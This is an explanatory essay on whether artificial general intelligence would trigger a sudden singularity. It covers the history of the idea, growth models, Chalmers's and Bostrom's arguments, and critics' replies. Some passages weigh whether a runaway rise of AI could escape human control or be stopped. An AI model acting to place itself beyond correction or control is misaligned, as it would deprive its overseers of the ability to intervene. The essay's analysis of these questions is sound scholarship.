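# Whether artificial general intelligence would bring a sudden singularity

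## What general AI, an intelligence explosion and a singularity are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do, at about human level or better. In debates about AI, a singularity is a moment when machine intelligence so far exceeds human intelligence that life afterwards barely resembles life before. Many people expect AGI to bring on a singularity almost at once. They expect the first general system to design a better one, which designs a better one still, until within days or weeks there is an intelligence that nobody can match or stop. This strong claim, the *sudden singularity*, requires much more than AGI being possible, and most of its other requirements concern how intelligence would grow over time.

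### The basic terms

Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for it using the sets of tests that psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against that standard because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that they already do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim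 held only under definitions based on task performance. Economic definitions were inconclusive because there was too little evidence about how far AI replaces workers, and the remaining families did not support the claim.

This disagreement has limited bearing on the question of a singularity, because skill at AI research is what would start the process. A system could have plenty of that skill and still fail a test of, say, long-term memory.

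*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Its supposed cause is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this term for everything from AI that helps a mostly human team to AI that does all the work, not just for a program that rewrites its own code unaided. This usage also includes cases where the gains soon die out, so the term does not imply any particular speed.

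An *intelligence explosion* is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by recursive self-improvement, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is a *software intelligence explosion* if better algorithms, data and code drive it while the stock of chips stays fixed.

### Where the words come from

The idea is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and finds the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 text by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good named the explosion in 1965 and defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people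 can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep control of it.

Good thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen, but he did not estimate in this passage how long the explosion would last. He also did not say that it would be unstoppable, and his proviso about docility leaves that open.

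Both additions are in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge prepared for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, through computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He thought it would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The change might come "in the blink of an eye, an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge called this the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He cites an earlier use of the word in Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a 1950s conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have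 had ordinary technical progress in mind.

Vinge's support for these additions is weaker than his prose suggests. He admits to having "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals, for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. He argues separately that nobody can prevent the Singularity, because a law against some advance in automation merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a reason to doubt that governments could keep people from building superhuman AI, but it does not by itself show that the rise would be too quick for anyone to interrupt.

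The word "singularity" has since taken on a looser meaning. In the newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses "living through the singularity" to describe a period already under way. In this sense, a singularity can last for months instead of happening almost instantly.

### Three claims of rising strength

Much confusion goes away once one pulls apart three claims:

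1. AGI is possible.
2. Once AGI exists, AI will speed up the progress of AI.
3. The resulting rise to superintelligence will be nearly instantaneous, and nobody will be able to stop it.

Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it, so evidence for a weaker claim may not support a stronger one. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* also divides Vinge's idea into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence, those computers "rapidly and repeatedly" increase their own intelligence, and the world changes beyond recognition. The division is useful, but the second step includes the word "rapidly". Anyone who accepts that step merely because AI will help with AI research has also accepted, without an argument, that the increase will be fast.

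A person can accept that AGI is possible and that it will improve itself, yet reject the sudden singularity. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory finishes an AI as good as its own researchers, and that each generation of AI then helps to build the next, so that intelligence (assuming it can be measured) doubles every two years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so it would arrive in 2050. Thorstad (2024) makes this calculation in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and adds that at 2 percent a year the same increase would take almost 350 years. The 2030 scenario includes AGI, recursive self-improvement and eventually superintelligence, but it also leaves twenty years in which to pass laws, change course or switch things off.

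Some people hold such mixed positions. The philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumptions about growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the prospect of powerful AI seriously and imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he rejects the idea that it would transform the world within "seconds or days".

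### The shapes of growth

Since the dispute is about growth, a little mathematics helps. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises at a given moment. A common way to model self-improvement, which Ord sets out, is to let that rate depend on how capable AI already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent p sets the shape of the curve. If p = 0, capability has no effect on progress and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, doubling A raises the rate of progress but less than doubles it, so growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential. If p = 1, the rate is proportional to A and growth is exponential, like money earning compound interest. An account that earns 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, then doubles again in the next 70.

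Above p = 1 the doublings themselves speed up, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Take the simplest case, with k = 1 and p = 2, and let A equal 1 at the start:

dA/dt = A^2

Dividing both sides by A^2 and integrating gives −1/A = t + C. Since A = 1 when t = 0, the constant C is −1, and so

A = 1/(1 − t)

The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit, and at t = 1 the formula divides by zero. This is a *mathematical singularity*, a point in time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. Linear and exponential growth from the same start remain finite at every point in time.

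| Time t | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" is slightly inaccurate, because an exponential has a fixed doubling time, whereas ever-shorter intervals between generations require faster growth. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that under dA/dt = A log A (with A above 1), growth eventually overtakes every exponential yet stays finite at every date. The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1 divided by the growth rate, from the starting level to infinity. This is 1 for dA/dt = A^2 starting at A = 1, and infinite for A log A.

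A mathematical singularity is also different from a sudden one, and an exponent above 1 is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the sudden kind. The unit of time in the worked case could be a week or a century, and k has to be measured to find out which. If k is one tenth per year, A reaches infinity after ten years, and the first doubling takes five. Conversely, capability that grew exponentially and doubled every day would increase a thousandfold in ten days without a mathematical singularity.

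People who use hyperbolic models generally expect them to stop matching reality before the curve reaches infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects actual infinity. Felten goes further in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied beneath the post that human population had done so, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001 percent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano has the stronger case about past growth, but the most famous forecast based on a hyperbolic curve was also about population, and it was wrong.

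### The population that did not become infinite

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, observed that crowding usually slows a population's growth, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle. They suggested that humans might be an exception. Because people communicate and cooperate, larger numbers might make them better at surviving, and the growth rate would then rise with the population. The three engineers fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent was about 2, which makes their equation nearly the same as the one worked above. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7 percent.

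The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit itself was serious. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that Napoleon could have used the same formula, with the population evidence of his day, to predict the date to within 30 years.

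The forecast stayed close to actual population for decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994. But the growth rate had started to fall much earlier. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, it peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and has declined since. The formula required growth of about 1.6 percent in 1963 and nearly 3 percent by 1993. Because population had been growing faster than the formula required, it built up a lead that kept the totals close to the forecast for three decades after the growth rate began to fall.

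For the first day of 2026, the formula gives roughly 205 billion people. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (IPS, 2026) puts the actual figure for the year at 8.3 billion, and the United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. People chose to have fewer children, which the equation had no term for. Von Foerster may not have been troubled by the error. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, recalls it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). The paper itself also called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady.

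Thorstad's lesson for AI is that a curve can fit for decades, or in this case for most of two thousand years, and still break. A record of accelerating growth therefore does not show that the acceleration will last through many more tenfold increases. Ord observes, however, that a hyperbola that fails before infinity may still have been right over an enormous range. World population did not quite triple after 1960, but an AI curve that broke only after a thousandfold rise would offer little comfort, and the population case does not show where the break would come. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restart the old loop between people and technology, since money would then buy researchers directly.

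### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now helps write the code of new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, so recursive self-improvement in Ord's inclusive sense has begun, though people still direct the work. In January, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). No sudden singularity has occurred, and whether the best current systems already count as AGI depends on the definition.

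## How the argument from general AI to a singularity runs

Good made his argument in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reformulated it as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By "singularity" he means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not it is quick. His argument therefore does not establish a sudden singularity, even if it succeeds completely.

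### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers uses three labels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, and it corresponds to superintelligence. The argument runs as follows, with every line subject to the proviso "absent defeaters":

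1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will arrive before too long.

A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop building such systems would be a defeater. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

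Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

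Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, and making a brain simulation more exact stops making it more intelligent beyond a certain point. Machine learning looks more promising, because people who have trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

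The last step, from AI+ to AI++, follows Good's argument, in which each machine designs a better one. Chalmers requires each machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed ratio. If each is 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence after n generations is 1.1^n times the starting level, which is more than 100 times that level by the 49th generation. By mathematical induction, the series eventually passes any finite level of intelligence, including whatever level counts as superintelligence.

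The induction does not determine how long this takes. If each generation lasts two years, 49 generations take 98 years, and if each lasts a week, they take less than a year. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which faster computers design still faster ones, and notes that either could happen without the other.

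The timing matters even though Chalmers allows centuries. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 articles about his paper, and he replied in a second article titled *The Singularity*. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Three centuries would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ but fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

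### The proportionality thesis

The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again, the series never stops.

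Suppose instead that the gains halve, so that a 10 percent improvement is followed by one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total improvement is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Each generation in this series is better than the last, but no generation ever gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point. In this case, recursive self-improvement by AGI could continue forever without producing superintelligence.

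A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parallel argument that also shows how much depends on the thesis. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would expect the explosion. Chalmers suggests that proportionality probably fails here, since a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the brain's capacity sets a limit. He adds that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, which is an empirical question that the form of the argument cannot settle.

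In the 2010 paper, Chalmers offers one observation as evidence for the thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but that it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

The first of Thorstad's two objections is that evidence from one point on a curve does not show what happens along the rest of it. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A sceptic can accept that small gains in design ability brought enormous returns then and still expect the returns to shrink later. Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold indefinitely, and he says it could apply to just one class of AI systems over a limited number of generations. But a hundredfold rise still takes 49 successive gains of 10 percent, and the Turing example is evidence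 for at most one of them.

His other objection is that design ability and intelligence are different things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, the example does not show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability.

Chalmers had partly prepared for this with a version of the argument that leaves out intelligence. It assumes that people can build a machine with more of some ability, such as programming, than they have themselves. It also assumes that increasing this ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and that the ability is linked to others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If so, the first ability explodes and the others rise with it. Thorstad replies that the Turing example does not support this version either,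 because Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

Thorstad is right about the example. The revised argument is still an improvement, because people can check whether programs that are better at writing AI software lead to even better ones, generation after generation. AI systems that help build their successors have now provided the first few data points, more than Chalmers had in 2010 but far fewer than 49.

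Few of the commentators in 2012 examined this point closely. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever-smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, since each machine must surpass the last by a fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether people or machines will be able to build a series that meets the definitions. Chalmers found it a "mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, and thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

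As a fallback, Chalmers argues that AI could become much faster and more numerous even if its algorithms were already close to the best possible. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project, and considers it quite close to AI++. This argument requires a great deal of computing power but not proportionality.

### What could block the conclusion

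Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail to happen into the following kinds. He calls them all obstacles and uses "defeater" only for the last two.

| Kind of obstacle | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No ability keeps amplifying itself | Humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence; humans cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves; the gains shrink with each generation |
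| Correlational | One ability explodes but the abilities people care about do not rise with it | AI gets better and better at programming but not at solving scientific or social problems |
| Situational defeater | Circumstances prevent systems from using their abilities | Global war, a technological accident, a shortage of energy or money |
| Motivational defeater | Those who could build the next system do not want to, or others stop them | A legal ban; an AI that sees no benefit in creating its successor |

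Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He doubts that humans are near an upper limit on intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one so recently. His answer on correlation relies on the idea that a system good at design can build another system with abilities it lacks itself.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, and they could come from people or from the machines. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Another possible reply is that a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent successors would be enough to make the explosion inevitable. Chalmers accepts that this may be true of the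 first AI+, but other AI+ systems may keep a later one under control.

Chalmers therefore concedes a lot with the words "absent defeaters". His conclusion is about what happens if no catastrophe intervenes and nobody chooses to stop the process or succeeds in stopping it. His argument doesn't prove that a singularity would be unstoppable, because he leaves open whether it could be stopped.

### How an equation reaches infinity in 18 months

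The philosopher Nick Bostrom dealt with speed more directly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. *Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit at the current level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He expects a fast or moderate one.

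Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's illustrative scenario, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from two assumptions.

One assumption is that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as the system's intelligence rises. Bostrom supposes that a constant amount of human effort has been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months. After one doubling, the same effort adds two units of intelligence in the time it once took to add one, so each unit must be half as hard to gain. This gives R = 1/I, where R is recalcitrance and I is intelligence.

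The other assumption is that the AI contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence. The path begins at the moment when the AI's contribution equals that of everybody else. Let I be 1 at that moment and let c stand for the constant human effort. Total effort is then c + cI, and

dI/dt = (c + cI) × I = cI(1 + I)

For human effort alone to double intelligence every 18 months, c has to be (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 per month. The solution is

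I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

where t is in months. The right-hand side starts at one half and reaches 1 at 18 months. No finite value of I makes the left-hand side equal to 1, so this is a mathematical singularity. The same formula puts the first doubling at 7.5 months and the thousandfold rise at 17.97 months, which matches Bostrom's 17.9 if one drops the last digit.

The rows below change one assumption at a time to show how much each contributes. They all use the same value of c and start from the same point.

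| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Falls as 1/I | 18 months | 15 years |
| People and AI | Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| People and AI | Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| People and AI | Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

Intelligence rises a thousandfold in a year and a half only if both assumptions hold. With either one alone, the rise takes more than 13 years, and intelligence doesn't become infinite in finite time. The table also strengthens Thorstad's complaint about arguing from a single point on a curve. The first doubling takes between 7.5 and 18 months in every case, so someone who had seen only that doubling would have little idea whether the thousandfold rise was months or millennia away.

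Bostrom did not expect infinite intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's critical review of Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only" and expected his assumption about recalcitrance to fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". The equation also treats improvement as compounding at every instant, although real AI systems arrive in generations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this difference is important for whether a model has a singularity at all. It is therefore fairer to ask whether recalcitrance would stay low for long enough to allow a thousandfold rise than to dismiss Bostrom because nothing grows to infinity.

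### Whether recalcitrance would stay low

Thorstad examined every detailed reason in the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book and found descriptions of low recalcitrance rather than arguments for it. Three of Bostrom's suggestions are plausible but modest. Engineers who had just simulated a human brain could probably make some quick improvements to the simulation. An AI trained on a small collection of text could learn from a much larger one, such as the Library of Congress. It could also run on more or better hardware. Thorstad accepts all this but sees no reason to think that it would be enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that "this knowledge has only taken us so far".

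Two other, more dramatic suggestions are that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, or that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad says these restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom's remaining support is historical. He says that a doubling of capability every 18 months at roughly constant effort would broadly match Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. Thorstad objects that research effort on chips rose many times over during this period, and that doubling transistors does not double intelligence. If he is right, recalcitrance has been rising, and the bottom row of the table is closer to the historical record than the row Bostrom used.

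One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* also thought the case for a faster takeoff was weak. An AI can benefit only once from unused hardware and unread text, and the reader suspected that both had already been used up. The argument for speed would then have to depend on a huge increase in optimisation power. In Bostrom's model, an increase in proportion to the AI's intelligence would not be enough, because with constant recalcitrance the thousandfold rise takes 13.5 years.

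Later defenders have mostly stopped claiming that improvement gets easier. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader argues that doublings of intelligence can come faster even if each is harder than the last. This only requires the AI's research output to grow faster than the difficulty. The reader was criticising a companion blog post by Thorstad for missing this point, and accepted that the paper avoids the mistake. On this view, the strongest case for an explosion is economic. If AI makes research labour cheap quickly enough, machines could soon supply orders of magnitude more of it than people, however anyone measures intelligence.

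This argument is better than Bostrom's because it is compatible with most of Thorstad's evidence. It also makes the dispute depend on two growth rates that researchers can try to measure. Estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggest that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

In another exchange beneath the same digest, a reader asked why the acceleration must be "sustained", as Thorstad's paper requires, and why a few days would not be enough. The reply was that a brief acceleration would produce something like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Both sides have a point, because the number of doublings matters more than how long they take.

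Supporters of the idea include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they warn that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into "months or less". They want governments to prepare now because the chance to act may disappear once an explosion begins. They say only that this could happen, and that it could take months, so their warning does not depend on a sudden singularity being likely.

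Thorstad and Chalmers also disagree less than the title *Against the singularity hypothesis* suggests. Chalmers claims a "prima facie case" and says he has no knockdown argument. Thorstad argues that extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence and that substantial confidence in it is not yet appropriate. His criticisms of the Turing example and of Bostrom's history convincingly show that these two well-known arguments do not establish an intelligence explosion, but the economic argument needs a separate answer.

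### Superhuman AI without a runaway

The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and said that most of this progress might come from people painfully programming it themselves. But he denied that runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence would follow. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) still thought it reasonable to suppose that AI will match and probably exceed human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children.

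Walsh gives half a dozen arguments against runaway growth. Some concern diminishing returns and the limits set by physics and computation. Another is that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also sees no reason why the human level should be the tipping point for runaway growth, though he allows that there may be one at some other level. Defenders reply that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence, but Walsh says this assumes what they need to prove, that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the process.

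Walsh considers his argument against Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ one of his strongest. He says the step confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A system may use machine learning to get better at understanding text without being able to improve the learning algorithm itself. People, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Walsh noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had not improved itself, and that every advance in the algorithms had come from human effort.

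The distinction is sound and is close to Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability. The example, however, is out of date, because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. According to Anthropic figures that Stan reports, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Walsh can still say that doing a quarter of the work is different from doing all of it, and that progress may remain slow even when machines do it all.

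In the 2025 article, Walsh adds a reason to doubt that even a very intelligent machine would overcome all resistance. He says that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence, when the real risk is power. AGI would have to operate within existing power structures, and one person's AGI would have to compete with another's. Walsh is objecting to a different part of the sudden singularity than Thorstad does. Even if intelligence rose as fast as Bostrom imagined, it could still meet resistance in the world.

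### Six conditions

For AGI to lead to a sudden singularity, all of the following have to be true:

1. Intelligence is a quantity, or a set of closely linked abilities, that can keep growing far beyond the human level.
2. AI can carry out the whole of AI research without people.
3. Improvements feed on themselves strongly enough that progress speeds up instead of dying away.
4. Each round of improvement becomes so short that the whole rise fits into days or weeks.
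5. Physics and computational complexity leave enough room for so large a rise.
6. The effects on the world come too quickly and too powerfully for anyone to respond.

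## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing

A claim such as "each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker" requires a numerical scale of intelligence. A ranking would not be enough, because it orders systems without measuring the distances between them. The scale must also extend well past the human level for an intelligence explosion to be possible. Some critics deny that any such scale exists, but most of Thorstad's argument about growth does not depend on their being right.

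### Intelligence without a ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He says people usually picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end and a genius near the high end. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

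His example supports only part of that conclusion. If one system scores 8 for language and 3 for spatial reasoning, and another scores 5 and 6, nobody can say which is more intelligent without deciding how much each ability counts. But a system that scores 9 and 7 is ahead of both, however much each ability counts. An AI that did nearly all cognitive work far better than the best humans would be ahead of people in much the same way, so superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence.

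Kelly also doubts that anyone will build such a system. No single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of thinking, because engineers who improve a design in one respect have to give something up in another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes a similar case from biology and markets, where competition favours whatever fits its niche best. It cites AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its designers built it for that one task. An AI that also had to do an unrelated task, such as folding laundry, would probably predict protein shapes less well.

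These trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A general system with much more computing power may still beat a specialist with less, and it can use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one. The paper points out that some large models get their breadth by sending each query to a specialised part of the model. If a collection of specialists could do AI research together, the collection could improve itself even if no single member was general.

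Kelly also argues that no physical quantity is known to be infinite, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. A sudden singularity needs a lot of room above the human level, not an infinite amount, and chess shows that there is room in at least one kind of thinking. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but programs that play far better are no longer particularly difficult to write. LeCun and his co-authors use Carlsen to show that humans are specialised, but the example shows equally well that people can be far below the limit of an ability they prize.

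### General or universal

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who co-wrote the specialisation paper, had put the point more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, saying there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence, a system that could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models roughly meet this description. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

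LeCun and his co-authors answer that people always have limited time and memory, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They rely on the *no free lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Someone who sees the first two digits and guesses the third will be right in exactly four of the eight cases, whatever rule they use, because each opening pair is followed by 0 once and by 1 once.

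However, the theorem counts every possible sequence equally, and most possible sequences have no pattern. The problems people care about do have patterns, and a system could be far better than humans at all of those problems while doing no better than chance on the rest. The paper's goal for the field is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they can't. If such an AI learned quickly and exceeded humans by a wide margin, most people would call it a superintelligence. A person can therefore agree with LeCun that general intelligence is an illusion and still expect superintelligence.

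### Skill and the ability to learn it

Part of the disagreement comes from shifting expectations. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he said in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that they still could not learn from experience.

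In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from those it has seen. By this definition, a program that reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, other things being equal, even though the two now play equally well. A high test score may show only that the developers used enough training data for the system to acquire that skill.

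This makes an intelligence explosion harder to identify. If each new AI system is more capable than the last because it used more data and computing power, intelligence in Chollet's sense may not be rising. Efficiency also has a limit on some tasks, since no learner can work out a stranger's telephone number without outside information. Skill gained from more data can still change the world. The distinction between skill and intelligence matters most in research, where a system has to solve problems that have no worked examples.

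### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain it. Psychologists usually measure *g* with the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among the people tested. In humans it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

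*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. It uses scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with results on all five core tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer notes that an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 percent.

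By this standard, AI has more general intelligence than people do, but the result has more mundane explanations. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes any two abilities look connected. The models also share much of their training data, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single mental capacity that would cause it.

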